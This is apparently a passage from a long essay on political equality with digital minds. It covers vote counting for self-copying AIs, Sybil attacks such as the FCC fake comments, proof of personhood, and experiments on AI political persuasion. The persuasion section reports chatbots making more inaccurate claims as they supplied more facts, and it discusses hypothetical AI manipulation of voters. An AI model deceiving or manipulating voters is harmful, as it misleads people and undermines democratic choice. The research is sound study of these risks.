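Making a copy to collect an entitlement is profitable when the copy costs less than the entitlement is worth to the copy's maker. At the running cost of $100 a year assumed in the basic-income example, a copy costs about 27 cents a day. If the copy needs to exist for only one day to assign a $100 voucher, and its maker would otherwise have spent $100 on the same campaign, the voucher is worth about 365 times what the copy cost. Under an open-ended budget, the millionth copy brings in as much as the first, so the maker has no reason to stop before the money runs out.

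A fixed pool weakens the incentive to copy, because each new copy takes part of its share from the lineage's existing copies. If H humans and N copies share a pool of P dollars equally, one more copy raises the lineage's total by roughly P × H ÷ (H + N)². With $100 million and one million humans, the first copy adds about $100 and the nine-millionth adds $1. A maker who could produce copies for $1 each would stop at about nine million, when the humans would have a tenth of the pool.

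Extra votes matter little until there are enough to change a result. If the humans split 520,000 to 480,000, then 40,001 copies voting with the minority can reverse the outcome, and another million would add nothing. Running 40,001 copies for a year would cost about $4 million, which the digital mind with $20 million could afford.

In these calculations, the maker pays to keep the copies running. If the copies can earn their own running costs, the maker may only have to pay to create them, and even a small entitlement could make copying worthwhile.

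### Remedies and the copy that disagrees

Copies do not stay identical. In Eric Schwitzgebel's *New in Draft*, an AI person called Shriya duplicates herself. One Shriya works as a scientist while the other stays at home with an infant, and their memories, values and habits gradually diverge. A rule that treats a person and all her copies as one voter may therefore become unfair as they diverge, even if it was fair when the copies were made.

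The table applies several rules to one million humans and one lineage, which has nine million minds in every row except the one on limited copying.

| Rule | Lineage's share of all votes | Vote of a copy that disagrees with its original |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 90% | One full vote |
| Creators share their vote with their copies | About a millionth | One nine-millionth of a vote, if all share equally |
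| One vote per lineage | About a millionth | None, unless it persuades most of the lineage |
| Seven-year wait for new copies | About a millionth, then 90% | None, then one full vote |
| Each mind may copy itself once a year | 0.1% after 10 years, 51% after 20 | One full vote |
| Half of all votes for humans, half for digital minds | 50% | A ninth of a human's vote |

Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". They suggest that creators might have to share their own voting power with their copies. This would remove the electoral motive for copying, because a creator and their copies would never have more than one vote in total.

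When copies share one vote, the rule for dividing it matters if they disagree. Suppose an original makes one copy, they fall out, and the copy makes eight more of itself. If the whole lineage shares the vote equally, the copy and its descendants now hold nine-tenths of it, so members can still gain influence within the lineage by copying themselves. If each mind instead divides only its own portion when it copies itself, the original keeps half a vote and the nine dissenters share the other half. The second rule is fairer to the original and still gives the dissenters a say.

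A single vote per lineage is harsher, because the majority within the lineage decides how to cast it. If five million copies favour one candidate and four million the other, the four million add nothing to their candidate's total. Bostrom and Shulman make a similar suggestion, that related AI instances might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, much as the law holds people responsible for what they did when they were younger. Their examples are intellectual property and reputation, so extending the idea to votes is an inference.

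A lineage rule also needs a way to decide when a new lineage begins. Schwitzgebel describes a continuum from exact duplicates, through minds adapted from a library of existing models, to children who blend the features of two parents. If any small change starts a new lineage, makers will slightly alter every copy. If every descendant belongs to the old lineage, an AI child who grew up separately would never get a vote of its own, and a child of two parents would belong to two lineages.

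A waiting period before copies can vote addresses a different abuse. Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy AI person creating a million duplicates just in time to register for an election. Eighteen years seems too long to make mature minds wait, so he considers seven, a typical wait for immigrants who want citizenship. At $100 a year per copy, seven years of running costs would raise the cost of 40,001 votes from $4 million to $28 million, which the digital mind with $20 million could not afford. But if the copies supported themselves, the original would not have to pay for them, and they could all vote after seven years. The original would still risk losing their votes, because they might form their own opinions during the wait.

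Limiting the rate of copying lets every copy keep a full vote, whatever it believes, but the limit has to be strict. Schwitzgebel points out that if each mind copies itself once a year, the population can grow a thousandfold in a decade. In the example, a single mind's lineage would outnumber the million humans after 20 years. He also considers designing AI persons to have children about as slowly and expensively as humans do. This would fit existing institutions, but the AI persons might find it needlessly restrictive.

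Enforcing any limit on copying would be intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman think society would have to be able to monitor privately owned computers. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a computer, report any crime, then discard its memory of everything else. They also suggest limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to reduce the incentive to make them. That would probably deter some makers, but it would penalise copies for an offence committed before they existed.

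Fixed blocs protect humans from being outnumbered, but a united lineage with half of all votes would need only one human ally to win. Requiring a majority in each bloc would prevent this but would let the lineage veto every law. Blocs also do not protect digital minds that have never copied themselves. A thousand such minds sharing a bloc with a lineage of nine million would have about 0.01% of the bloc's votes. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask but do not settle whether humans and artificial persons should live under one constitution or relate to each other more like separate peoples, and whether a member of one group could opt into the other's constitution.

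A combination of rules would probably work better than any single one. New copies could at first divide their maker's vote, then each gain a full vote after living separately for several years. This would recognise that copies diverge, but the lineage would still end up with 90% of the votes unless copying were also limited.

### Whether humans would accept the same rule

Shulman and Bostrom propose testing such measures by asking whether we could endorse the same rule for non-digital minds in analogous circumstances. They combine this test with two principles that Bostrom had earlier set out with Eliezer Yudkowsky, both about beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience.

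- *Substrate non-discrimination*: if the beings differ only in what they are made of, they have the same moral status.
- *Ontogeny non-discrimination*: if they differ only in how they came into existence, they have the same moral status.

Vote-sharing passes the test fairly easily if it applies to anyone who can make adult duplicates, human or digital. Identical twins can still have a vote each, because their parents did not have twins to win an election, and twins live separate lives for many years before they can vote. Vote-sharing is therefore justified because someone could otherwise manufacture votes, and the justification has little to do with how similar the voters are.

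Fixed blocs do worse. In the example, a digital mind that exactly reproduced a human's would have a vote worth a ninth of that human's, solely because of its substrate. The blocs might still be an acceptable compromise if humans would otherwise lose all influence, but the same argument would support reserving power for any group of humans that feared being outnumbered.

The ontogeny principle seems to count against vote-sharing too, because a copy gets less of a vote than an identical mind that came into existence some other way. Bostrom and Shulman reply that practical reasons can justify treating beings with equal moral status differently in some respects. This is plausible for a copy made last week but much less so for one that has lived independently for 30 years, particularly if, as Rawls thought, having an equal part in politics is central to being an equal citizen.

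### Whether such members can be counted

All these calculations assume that N has a definite value. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that it does for minds that can split and merge, because "one person, one vote" presupposes that persons are discrete, easy to count, and remain single individuals over time.

*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* calls a being that divides and recombines a "fission-fusion monster", and asks how many votes, stimulus cheques or chances of a college place it should get. If it divides into a thousand on election day and merges again the next morning, it counts as a thousand members or one depending on the day of the count.

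A rule of one vote per lineage avoids counting the minds within a lineage, but it leaves open how many votes a mind should have when it is formed by merging members of different lineages. If it has one vote, the members lose influence by merging, and if it has two, a single mind votes twice. A polity could settle this by convention, for instance by fixing each lineage's voting power on a registration date and ignoring later splits and mergers. This could stop anyone from gaining votes by splitting or merging before an election, though it would not determine how many persons there really were.

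### False identities in existing systems

In computer science, a Sybil attack is the use of many false identities to gain extra influence. *Navigating the Research Landscape of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023) quotes Douceur, who described such attacks in 2002 and thought them always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. The cases so far involve humans and ordinary software, so they are evidence of how easily someone can invent participants but not of how digital minds would behave.

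The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments before it repealed the US net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, in 2017. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*). A broadband industry group had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 49 cents each. The group's contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters, but they copied people's names and addresses from existing lists. One used data stolen in a breach. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

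Fake comments were also submitted in support of the rules. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that a 19-year-old student used automated software to submit 7.7 million of them under false names. Another 1.6 million came from an unknown source. This does not prove that the fakes affected the decision, since regulators must consider comments but do not decide by counting them. But the fakes did make the roughly four million genuine comments much harder to find.

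Fake participants can do more direct damage when a formula pays out more money for more participants. Gitcoin, which raises money for software and other public projects, uses *quadratic funding*, which matches donations in a way that favors projects with many donors. In its basic form, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. One donor giving $100 gets the project (√100)² = $100, with no matching money. If the same donor gives $1 from each of 100 accounts, the total is (100 × √1)² = $10,000. *New Online Communities* (2023) explains that this squared payout makes such systems vulnerable to people with multiple identities.

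*Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (Bernardineli, 2021) reports that Gitcoin's checks flagged 27.9% of users and 21.7% of contributions in the twelfth funding round, in 2021. In the fourteenth, they flagged 16,073 of 44,886 contributors, or 36%, and Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* estimates that this prevented losses of $879,000. A flag is not proof of fraud, and many flagged users seem to have been seeking giveaways of digital tokens rather than matching funds. But because the matching pool is fixed, they could still dilute other people's shares of it.

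Gitcoin's defences aim to make copies unprofitable. Its *Defending quadratic funding in grants round 10 and beyond* explains that identity checks raise the cost of each extra account. Unverified donors also attracted only half the usual matching money, so a false account was worth less.

Some online organisations give one vote for each digital coin rather than each person. Dividing 1,000 coins among 1,000 accounts gains nothing, since the total is still 1,000 votes. But *Navigating the Research Landscape of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* notes that coin voting produces strong rule by the wealthy, which fair value is meant to prevent.

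### Proof of personhood

A better defence would establish that each account belongs to a different person. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, argues that this can be done without knowing who anyone is. His preferred method is a "pseudonym party", a public event where people gather in an enclosed space. After the doors close, they leave one at a time, and an organiser scans one code from each person's phone or card. Everyone can check that the published list contains no more codes than there were people at the event. Until the next event, each code serves as an anonymous token that its holder can use to vote online or enter a lottery for a citizens' jury.

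Such a token works as a personhood credential, which proves that an account belongs to one distinct person without revealing who that person is. Ford thinks the alternatives are weaker because biometrics such as fingerprints threaten privacy and exclude some people. Networks in which people vouch for one another are also weaker, in his view, because a cheater with enough patience can collect several identities from separate groups of acquaintances.

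Pseudonym parties, Ford's method of counting people in person, would have stopped most of the fake comments on net neutrality, because inventing a name does not produce another person to attend. The method relies on each human having only one body, which can be in only one place at a time. A human who shows up in person therefore proves both that they are human and that they have not already been counted.

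A polity with digital members needs to separate the question of what kind of mind a claimant is from the question of whether it is distinct from other claimants. Ford designed his system to exclude non-human entities, so it would give digital members no tokens. Admitting robot bodies would not help, because one mind could send a thousand robots, while many other minds might have none. A puzzle that only digital minds could solve would identify the kind of mind, but equal shares depend on telling individual minds apart, and every copy would pass the puzzle as easily as the original.

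Secret keys, the long numbers that computers use to prove who is communicating, do not solve the problem either. A mind that copies itself can also copy its key. If the key works once per election, the original and its copies share one vote, and whichever uses the key first casts it, even if the others disagree. If the authorities issue a new key to any mind without one, a copy can delete its inherited key and apply for a new one.

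The polity would instead need a register of when and where each digital mind began running, which would again require monitoring private computers. Issuing one credential per processor would be simpler, but members could then gain votes by buying hardware.

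## Whether greater ability is an unfair source of influence

Even if a polity had a fair rule for counting copies and kept every member's fortune small, a digital mind that read each bill overnight and wrote better speeches than anyone else would have far more influence than a bus driver. Philosophers disagree about whether such an advantage is unfair. They were writing about humans, whose abilities differ much less, so applying their accounts to digital minds is an inference.

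### The gap in Rawls's definition

Rawls's guarantee of fair value compares only "similarly gifted and motivated" citizens, so it seems to permit any amount of influence that comes from ability alone.

But in his criticism of *Buckley*, Rawls also wrote that a just political process must stop people with more property, "and the greater skills of organization which accompany them", from controlling elections to their advantage. The two passages are consistent if skill is an unfair advantage only when it comes from wealth. On that reading, someone who learned to run meetings at an expensive school has an unfair advantage, but a bus driver with a natural talent for oratory does not.

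This distinction is hard to apply to digital minds, because someone paid for nearly all of their abilities. A digital mind with no money of its own may reason very well because its developer spent a fortune designing it. If any ability that money bought is an advantage of class, digital minds have almost no gifts in Rawls's sense. If only the mind's own wealth matters, the same mind is gifted, like a human with lucky genes. Edmundson reads Rawls as also requiring roughly equal chances to develop political skill, which would help poor humans catch up with rich ones, but no amount of schooling would enable a human to read a thousand times faster.

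Wodak (2024), in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, finds a similar problem with motivation. Poverty often keeps people from voting by making them lose interest in politics. When it does, the aim of giving equally motivated citizens equal influence conflicts with the aim of stopping poverty from reducing turnout. Ability raises the same problem. If wealth makes members more capable, a society could give equally capable members equal chances of political influence and still let the rich rule.

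### What political equality should equalise

Most philosophers of democracy think a state should equalise people's opportunities for influence rather than their actual influence. Harry Brighouse, whom Wodak quotes, asks why it should matter if Julian, who loves public life, has more influence than Sandy, who would rather "hone his psychic talents". Brighouse wants influence to be equally available to people whatever their income or wealth.

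Brighouse's measure of available influence counts great ability as a source of inequality, although his main concern is wealth. He measures a person's available influence by how likely they would be to get their way if everyone took part in politics and we knew nothing about what the others wanted. A digital mind that could persuade most people would score very highly, even if it had no money.

Ronald Dworkin distinguished *impact*, the difference a person makes through their own vote, from *influence*, which includes the difference they make by persuading others. In a town of 1,000 voters, a digital mind that persuades 300 people has the same impact as a human who persuades nobody, but more influence. Dworkin thought a democracy should generally keep impact roughly equal but should not try to equalise influence. Equalising influence would mean treating the greater influence of charismatic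 or experienced people as a defect and reducing it as far as possible. As Li (2022) explains, Dworkin held that a just distribution of resources already respects citizens equally, so equality gives them no further claim to political power.

Dworkin later qualified this view. *Political Equality, Epistocracy, and Expensive Tastes* reports that he was alarmed by the amount of money in American politics and wrote in 1996 that each citizen should have a fair and reasonably equal opportunity to command attention for their views. This principle would limit how much of voters' time a digital mind could take up, but not how convincing it could be.

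He also judged political arrangements by their results. He was willing to give residents of very poor districts more voting power if this led to more just decisions. Wodak objects that the same reasoning would favour rich districts whenever the rich happened to vote for more equality. It would also favour digital minds if they voted more justly than humans.

Niko Kolodny thinks people have a complaint when their society makes them inferior to others, for instance by giving others more power. As Cox (2022) describes in *Democracy and Social Equality*, avoiding such inferiority seems to require democracy, because members of a society can hardly relate as equals if some have less opportunity to influence its decisions.

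On Kolodny's account, it should matter how long a digital mind's advantage lasts. Someone who expects to lose every debate to the same digital mind for the rest of their life is much closer to having a superior than someone who loses a debate to a neighbour and may win the next one. But the digital mind would still have to persuade other voters, who could refuse, so the complaint against it is weaker than it would be against someone with a thousand votes.

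Wodak defends the unpopular view that political equality means equality of influence itself. His main example is a 1962 Australian law that gave all First Nations adults the right to vote in federal elections but exempted them from compulsory enrolment. Other citizens had to vote or risk a fine. Officials wanted to avoid international embarrassment, but also feared a backlash if First Nations voters seemed to affect a result. The exemption lasted until 1983. Wodak argues that it took away no opportunity, since First Nations citizens could vote or stay at home without penalty, but that it made them political inferiors by making them less likely to vote and so reducing their actual influence.

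One objection to requiring equal influence is that the state would have to silence persuasive people. Wodak imagines a dull pundit with no audience who envies the journalist Ezra Klein, and replies that political equality governs what the state owes its citizens. The pundit can't demand that the state silence Klein or make Klein's listeners switch to a worse podcast, because free speech limits what the state may do. But the state should take reasonable steps to bring everyone into politics, such as making voting compulsory. Wodak adds that persuasive people also have more *opportunity* for influence, so they pose the same problem for the usual view that citizens should have equal opportunity.

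The Australian example gives at least as much support to the narrower conclusion that a state must not encourage some citizens to take part in politics more than others. That rule would forbid a government from consulting digital minds while ignoring humans, but it would not make a digital mind's success in debate unfair.

Wodak's account is more useful as a guide to what officials should do. He compares the state to a research assistant working for two coauthors, one of whom has lost interest and stopped giving instructions. An assistant who has to treat them as equals can't just follow the coauthor who still gives instructions, and must ask the silent one what they want. Likewise, a planning office that received a superb submission from a digital mind and nothing from the bus drivers could ask the drivers what they want.

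### Better reasons, manipulation and volume

A digital mind that opposes a town's housing plan could use its ability in very different ways. It might find a flaw in the drainage calculations that every human had missed. It might work out what each voter fears and write each of them a misleading letter about it. Or it might answer every consultation, attend every meeting and write to every councillor daily. The table shows which of these uses would probably count as unfair under each account.

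| What should be equal | Better reasons | Manipulation | Volume of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of the similarly gifted | Fair, unless wealth bought the ability | The definition does not exclude it | Unfair if wealth pays for it and it crowds others out |
| Availability of influence | Unfair on Brighouse's measure | Unfair on Brighouse's measure | Unfair on Brighouse's measure |
| Impact, with a fair chance of attention | Fair | Needs a separate objection | Unfair if it crowds others out |
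| Social standing | Unfair only if it creates a lasting superior | Unfair if it gives one member power over others | Unfair only if it creates a lasting superior |
| Influence itself | The state should help others catch up | Wrong for separate reasons | The state should narrow the gap, within the limits of free speech |

Brighouse's measure gives an implausible answer when influence comes from having better reasons. If a town builds working drains because a digital mind found a mistake, the town has no reason to regret the digital mind's influence. Estlund lists other sources of extra influence, including social connections, good looks and debating skill, and thinks some of these may well be regrettable. But he argues that if equal respect for persons permits people with better reasons to have more influence, unequal influence can't be disrespectful in itself. Méndez (2014), in *Equal Opportunity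 and Good Democratic Outcomes*, similarly argues that good decisions require some people to have more influence, so a democracy needs an idea of equal opportunity that allows for this.

Estlund's claim is about settings in which people appreciate good reasons. Humans can check a drainage calculation, perhaps with an engineer's help. But if a digital mind's argument about tax policy ran to 10,000 steps, most voters could only decide whether to trust it, and its influence would come from its reputation. Skill at finding reasons also doesn't by itself make a mind a better guide to what to do, because a very able mind could find good reasons for almost any conclusion and publish only those that served its interests. Even if every published reason were sound, voters could end up as poorly informed as Bennett's reader of purely pro-Blue sources.

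Manipulation is wrong whether or not it is unequal. If all members could deceive one another equally well, their influence might be equal, but the election would be worse. Wodak gives the example of AI-generated phone calls that impersonated a candidate and told the candidate's supporters not to vote. One such effort cost a dollar and took twenty minutes. He thinks private citizens may try to change who votes, as canvassers do, but not by fraud, intimidation or manipulation. A letter that contains only true statements, chosen based on a voter's private fears, is harder to classify. A reasonable test is whether the letter would still persuade the voter if they knew how the sender had chosen the statements.

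Sheer volume is objectionable because political life has limited space, as Rawls argued. It is also the easiest of the three to regulate, because regulators can limit the number of letters without judging whether the contents are true, fair or well argued.

### Whether abler members should have more votes

If better reasons deserve more influence, perhaps people who are better at reasoning deserve more votes. Mill's 1861 proposal to give better-educated citizens extra votes rests on this idea. He rejected wealth as a test of wisdom, except as a temporary measure. Mráz (2023), in *Does Political Equality Require Equal Power?*, notes that Mill thought extra votes need not disrespect anyone, provided they went to people with superior political judgement.

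Rawls thought Mill's proposal might be just. He compared the state to a ship whose passengers let the captain steer because they think the captain knows more and wants to arrive safely as much as they do. To the extent that a state is like such a ship, he thought, political liberties matter less than the freedoms they protect.

Estlund argues in *One Person, at Least One Vote?* that Rawls's openness to unequal votes follows from Rawls's theory, which values political liberties mainly as a means of protecting other liberties. Many readers instead treat that openness as a slip.

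- *Fair value.* Rawls's guarantee may seem to rule out unequal votes. Estlund answers that it stops wealth and social power from dominating politics, and does not settle how many votes wisdom should bring.
- *Self-respect.* Having fewer votes may humiliate people. Estlund answers that the feeling counts against a law only if it is a reasonable response. Some white Americans may feel threatened by the growing non-white share of the population, but that doesn't make the change unjust.
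- *Reasonable disagreement.* Any test of competence may be open to fair objection. For example, education is correlated with race and class, which could cancel out whatever wisdom it brings. Estlund takes this reply seriously but thinks its supporters must still show why it should outweigh better protection for everyone's other liberties.

The appeal to reasonable disagreement is the strongest of these replies in a society with digital minds. A test of reasoning speed or factual knowledge would separate digital minds from humans almost perfectly, so humans could fairly suspect that it measured what kind of mind someone had. Digital minds could just as fairly object to a test of practical experience that required them to have raised a child.

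The comparison with a ship is also less convincing for digital minds. A captain drowns if the ship sinks, but a digital mind might lose nothing if a city's hospitals closed or its air became unbreathable. Its greater knowledge would then not assure humans that it would use extra votes to protect them. Mill's argument depends on the wise having better judgement and on there being some reason to expect them to care about everyone else.

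The number of extra votes matters too. Suppose one million humans have one vote each and 10,000 digital minds have three. The digital minds hold 30,000 of 1,030,000 votes, or 2.9%, enough to matter only in close elections. With 101 votes each, they would hold a majority and could ignore the humans. Digital minds with good arguments could usually gain more than 2.9% of the vote by persuading people, who could still refuse. Extra votes would help them most when persuasion had failed, which is also when humans would have the most reason to object.

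Estlund's reading could even favour humans. He suggests that a society might give extra votes to groups whose liberties or interests are persistently at risk, because this would lead to more just decisions. Humans living among far more numerous and capable digital minds could be such a group. Mráz accepts that a permanent minority may need more than equal power to have equal status, but thinks unequal power is a real drawback that a society should minimise. On that view, extra votes for humans would need regular review, and would be hard to defend if strong constitutional rights protected humans just as well.

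### Remedies for unequal ability

Equal speaking time is the most familiar of the rules of order that Rawls accepted. If a council sets aside an hour for 20 speakers, each gets three minutes, however clever they are. But if 180 copies of one digital mind also sign up, each speaker gets 18 seconds, so the council would need to allot time by lineage. Even then, a digital mind could use its three minutes to deliver the best of 1,000 speeches it had tested on simulated councillors.

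A cap on volume could apply to letters and consultation responses as well as speeches. Suppose a council's staff can read 2,000 letters a month. If 1,000 humans send one each and a digital mind sends 19,000, staff who choose letters at random will read only about a tenth of the humans' letters. If the council accepts at most ten letters a month from each human or lineage, it will accept 1,010 and can read them all. Few humans would notice the limit, and ten letters are enough to explain a drainage error. The cap should exempt replies, since voters who ask a digital mind questions have chosen to give it their attention. It would also need a rule against paying humans to send letters under their own names, which would be as hard to enforce as the ban on conduit donations.

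Disclosure works better against manipulation. The law could require anyone who sent many versions of a political message to publish them all and state which groups received each one. Journalists could then see, for example, that a campaign had promised lower rents to tenants and higher rents to landlords. A label stating only that a digital mind wrote the message would be cruder. It would warn voters about honest digital members as well as dishonest ones, and might lead people to ignore a good argument because of who made it. A disclosure rule that applied equally to human campaigns would avoid that problem, but it would not help voters judge an argument they couldn't follow.

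The most ambitious remedy is to give every human an AI adviser that matches the most capable digital mind. This would raise humans' ability without restricting anyone's speech. An adviser could check the drainage calculation, find the reasons a one-sided campaign left out, and warn its user that a letter was exploiting a private fear. It could cost less than running a separate mind of that ability for every citizen, because many people could share the same analysis of a bill.

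Giving each person an AI adviser would not make humans as capable as digital minds. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 15,000 words in an hour, however quickly the adviser writes. The adviser therefore has to decide what to leave out of its summary of a 900-page bill, and its user can't check that decision without reading much of the bill. A user who always followed its advice would, in effect, be letting the adviser decide how they vote.

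An equally capable adviser might also have a claim to be a member itself, which would make it hard to justify having it serve a human. Developers might avoid this by building a highly capable system without the moral powers that Rawls thought membership required. This may be feasible if Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right that those powers are unlikely to appear by accident. People who think sentience is what matters would also want evidence that the adviser had no feelings.

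The adviser's usefulness for political equality depends mostly on who controls it. Suppose a million humans use the same adviser, and its owner biases it so that 2% of them switch from one candidate to the other. The margin changes by 40,000 votes, though each user may have noticed nothing odd. A government that ran the adviser could use it to stay in power, and a company could use it to avoid regulation. If digital minds designed it, humans would be relying on the members whose influence it was supposed to balance.

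Public money could let each human choose among AI advisers with different owners, much as a campaign voucher lets them choose which candidates to fund. The law could give the owners a duty of loyalty to users, like a lawyer's duty to a client. Independent testers could ask every adviser the same political questions while posing as users with different views, and publish any differences in the answers. Separate ownership would offer little protection if all the advisers ran on one developer's model, since they could share the same political bias.

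## How far AI systems exceed humans at political persuasion

How much a polity needs remedies for unequal ability depends on the size of the gap. Researchers have measured this gap for one political skill, persuasion, by having AI systems and humans argue with members of the public. In these experiments the AI systems were tools and the audiences were human, so applying the results to digital minds is an inference.

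### AI against debaters and canvassers

The hardest test so far compared chatbots with people who had a record of winning arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or a chatbot that argued for it, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a nonpolitical topic. The chatbots ran on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

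The chatbots raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control group. Every group of humans did worse.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Humans' effect (points) | Chatbots' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 laypeople | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 7 days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
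| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid research, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them argue with the chatbot that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The chatbots' lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 when each group was compared with the chatbots in its own experiment, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance. No individual human clearly beat the average chatbot.

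The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7p, and the chatbot increased it by about 21p.

This test largely supersedes earlier ones, which used older models and weaker opponents. Salvi and colleagues' 2025 experiment on personalised debate with GPT-4 and *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) had suggested that chatbots could match or beat ordinary people recruited online, even when those people were paid bonuses for persuading. The wider evidence at the time was mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes studies in which AI did at least as well as humans and others in which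 it did worse, and attributes much of the variation to context.

Most of the effect in the 2026 experiments had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered about their policy views, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A single conversation long before an election would therefore change few votes, but one in the final week might change more. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

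### Speed, quantity and accuracy

The chatbots' messages averaged 294 words and began to arrive within a second, while the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made some chatbots write at the debaters' speed and length, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the chatbots' lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The slowed chatbots were about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who were about twice as persuasive as random laypeople. A limit on speed and length would thus remove chatbots' advantage over champions but still leave them more persuasive than ordinary citizens.

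A larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), first found the link between facts and persuasion. It collected 76,977 responses from British adults in three experiments. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers gave each model one of several strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift in their views.

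Models that supplied more facts were also less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with about 78% under the other strategies. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate. The average combination had an effect of 9.4 points, with 16% inaccurate.

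The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of this approach rather than the reason it works. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An honest persuader therefore has some hope of competing, but listeners' suspicion offers little protection against a dishonest one. In the 2026 experiments, participants who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

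Facts may matter less for other models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave models the same instruction to rely on information. The instruction made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive, but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. The number of facts is therefore a good explanation of why chatbots beat debaters in one set of experiments, but it doesn't explain all AI persuasion.

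### Candidates, advertisements and petitions

People may hold their views on a candidate more firmly than those on a policy they have seldom considered. For a December 2025 paper in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that the chatbots, which used models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek, moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland they moved opposing voters by up to 10 points, and about one participant in ten switched their voting intention. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained after a month. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

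Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with methods campaigns already use. In an August 2025 experiment with 12,988 Americans, a 30- to 60-second video from a human advocate increased the share of viewers who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, compared with an unrelated video. Conversations with chatbots increased it by 20.3 points. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 points for an advertisement in an earlier experiment. The conversations took much longer than the videos, so these results don't show that chatbots persuade more per minute. But a campaign may care more about the total effect, if voters are willing to spend that long talking to a chatbot.

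Persuading people to act seems to require something different from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with a chatbot for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about a neutral subject. The versions of the chatbot that changed the most opinions did not gain the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to gain signatures. The chatbots mainly changed the opinions of people who had disagreed, and mainly gained signatures from people who already agreed.

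A change in stated opinion therefore poorly predicts political action. None of these experiments measured whether anyone voted differently, and signing a petition takes less effort than voting.

### Outside a paid survey

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) observes that most persuasion studies ensure people see the message, whereas voters can ignore a campaign.

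Most voters ignore AI campaign messages. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate, used an AI assistant to text voters it thought were undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people received texts and just over 10,000, about 1%, replied. Taylor won easily, and no one measured the assistant's effect. If a tenth of those who replied had switched, as in the Canadian and Polish experiments, the assistant would have changed about 1,000 votes, or one for every 1,100 people texted. That is no better than the average for human campaigning in American general elections.

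Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports a similar experience at another firm, which sent 2.5 million texts in the first half of 2026 and had between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations. A minority of people talked at length, some for hours. By contrast, one Ohio voter received up to five political texts a day and found them extremely annoying. If more campaigns buy these tools, the share of voters who reply may well fall.

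Opponents can use the same systems. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey in which 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones used AI daily at work. In the experiments, each participant heard from only one persuader per conversation, so the results can't show what happens when two equally good chatbots argue for opposite sides. Their effects might cancel out, or the side that reaches more voters might win.

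A human candidate running against a persuasive digital mind can use a persuasive AI tool. The gap that matters is therefore between the digital mind and the best tool the candidate can obtain, and none of these experiments measures it.

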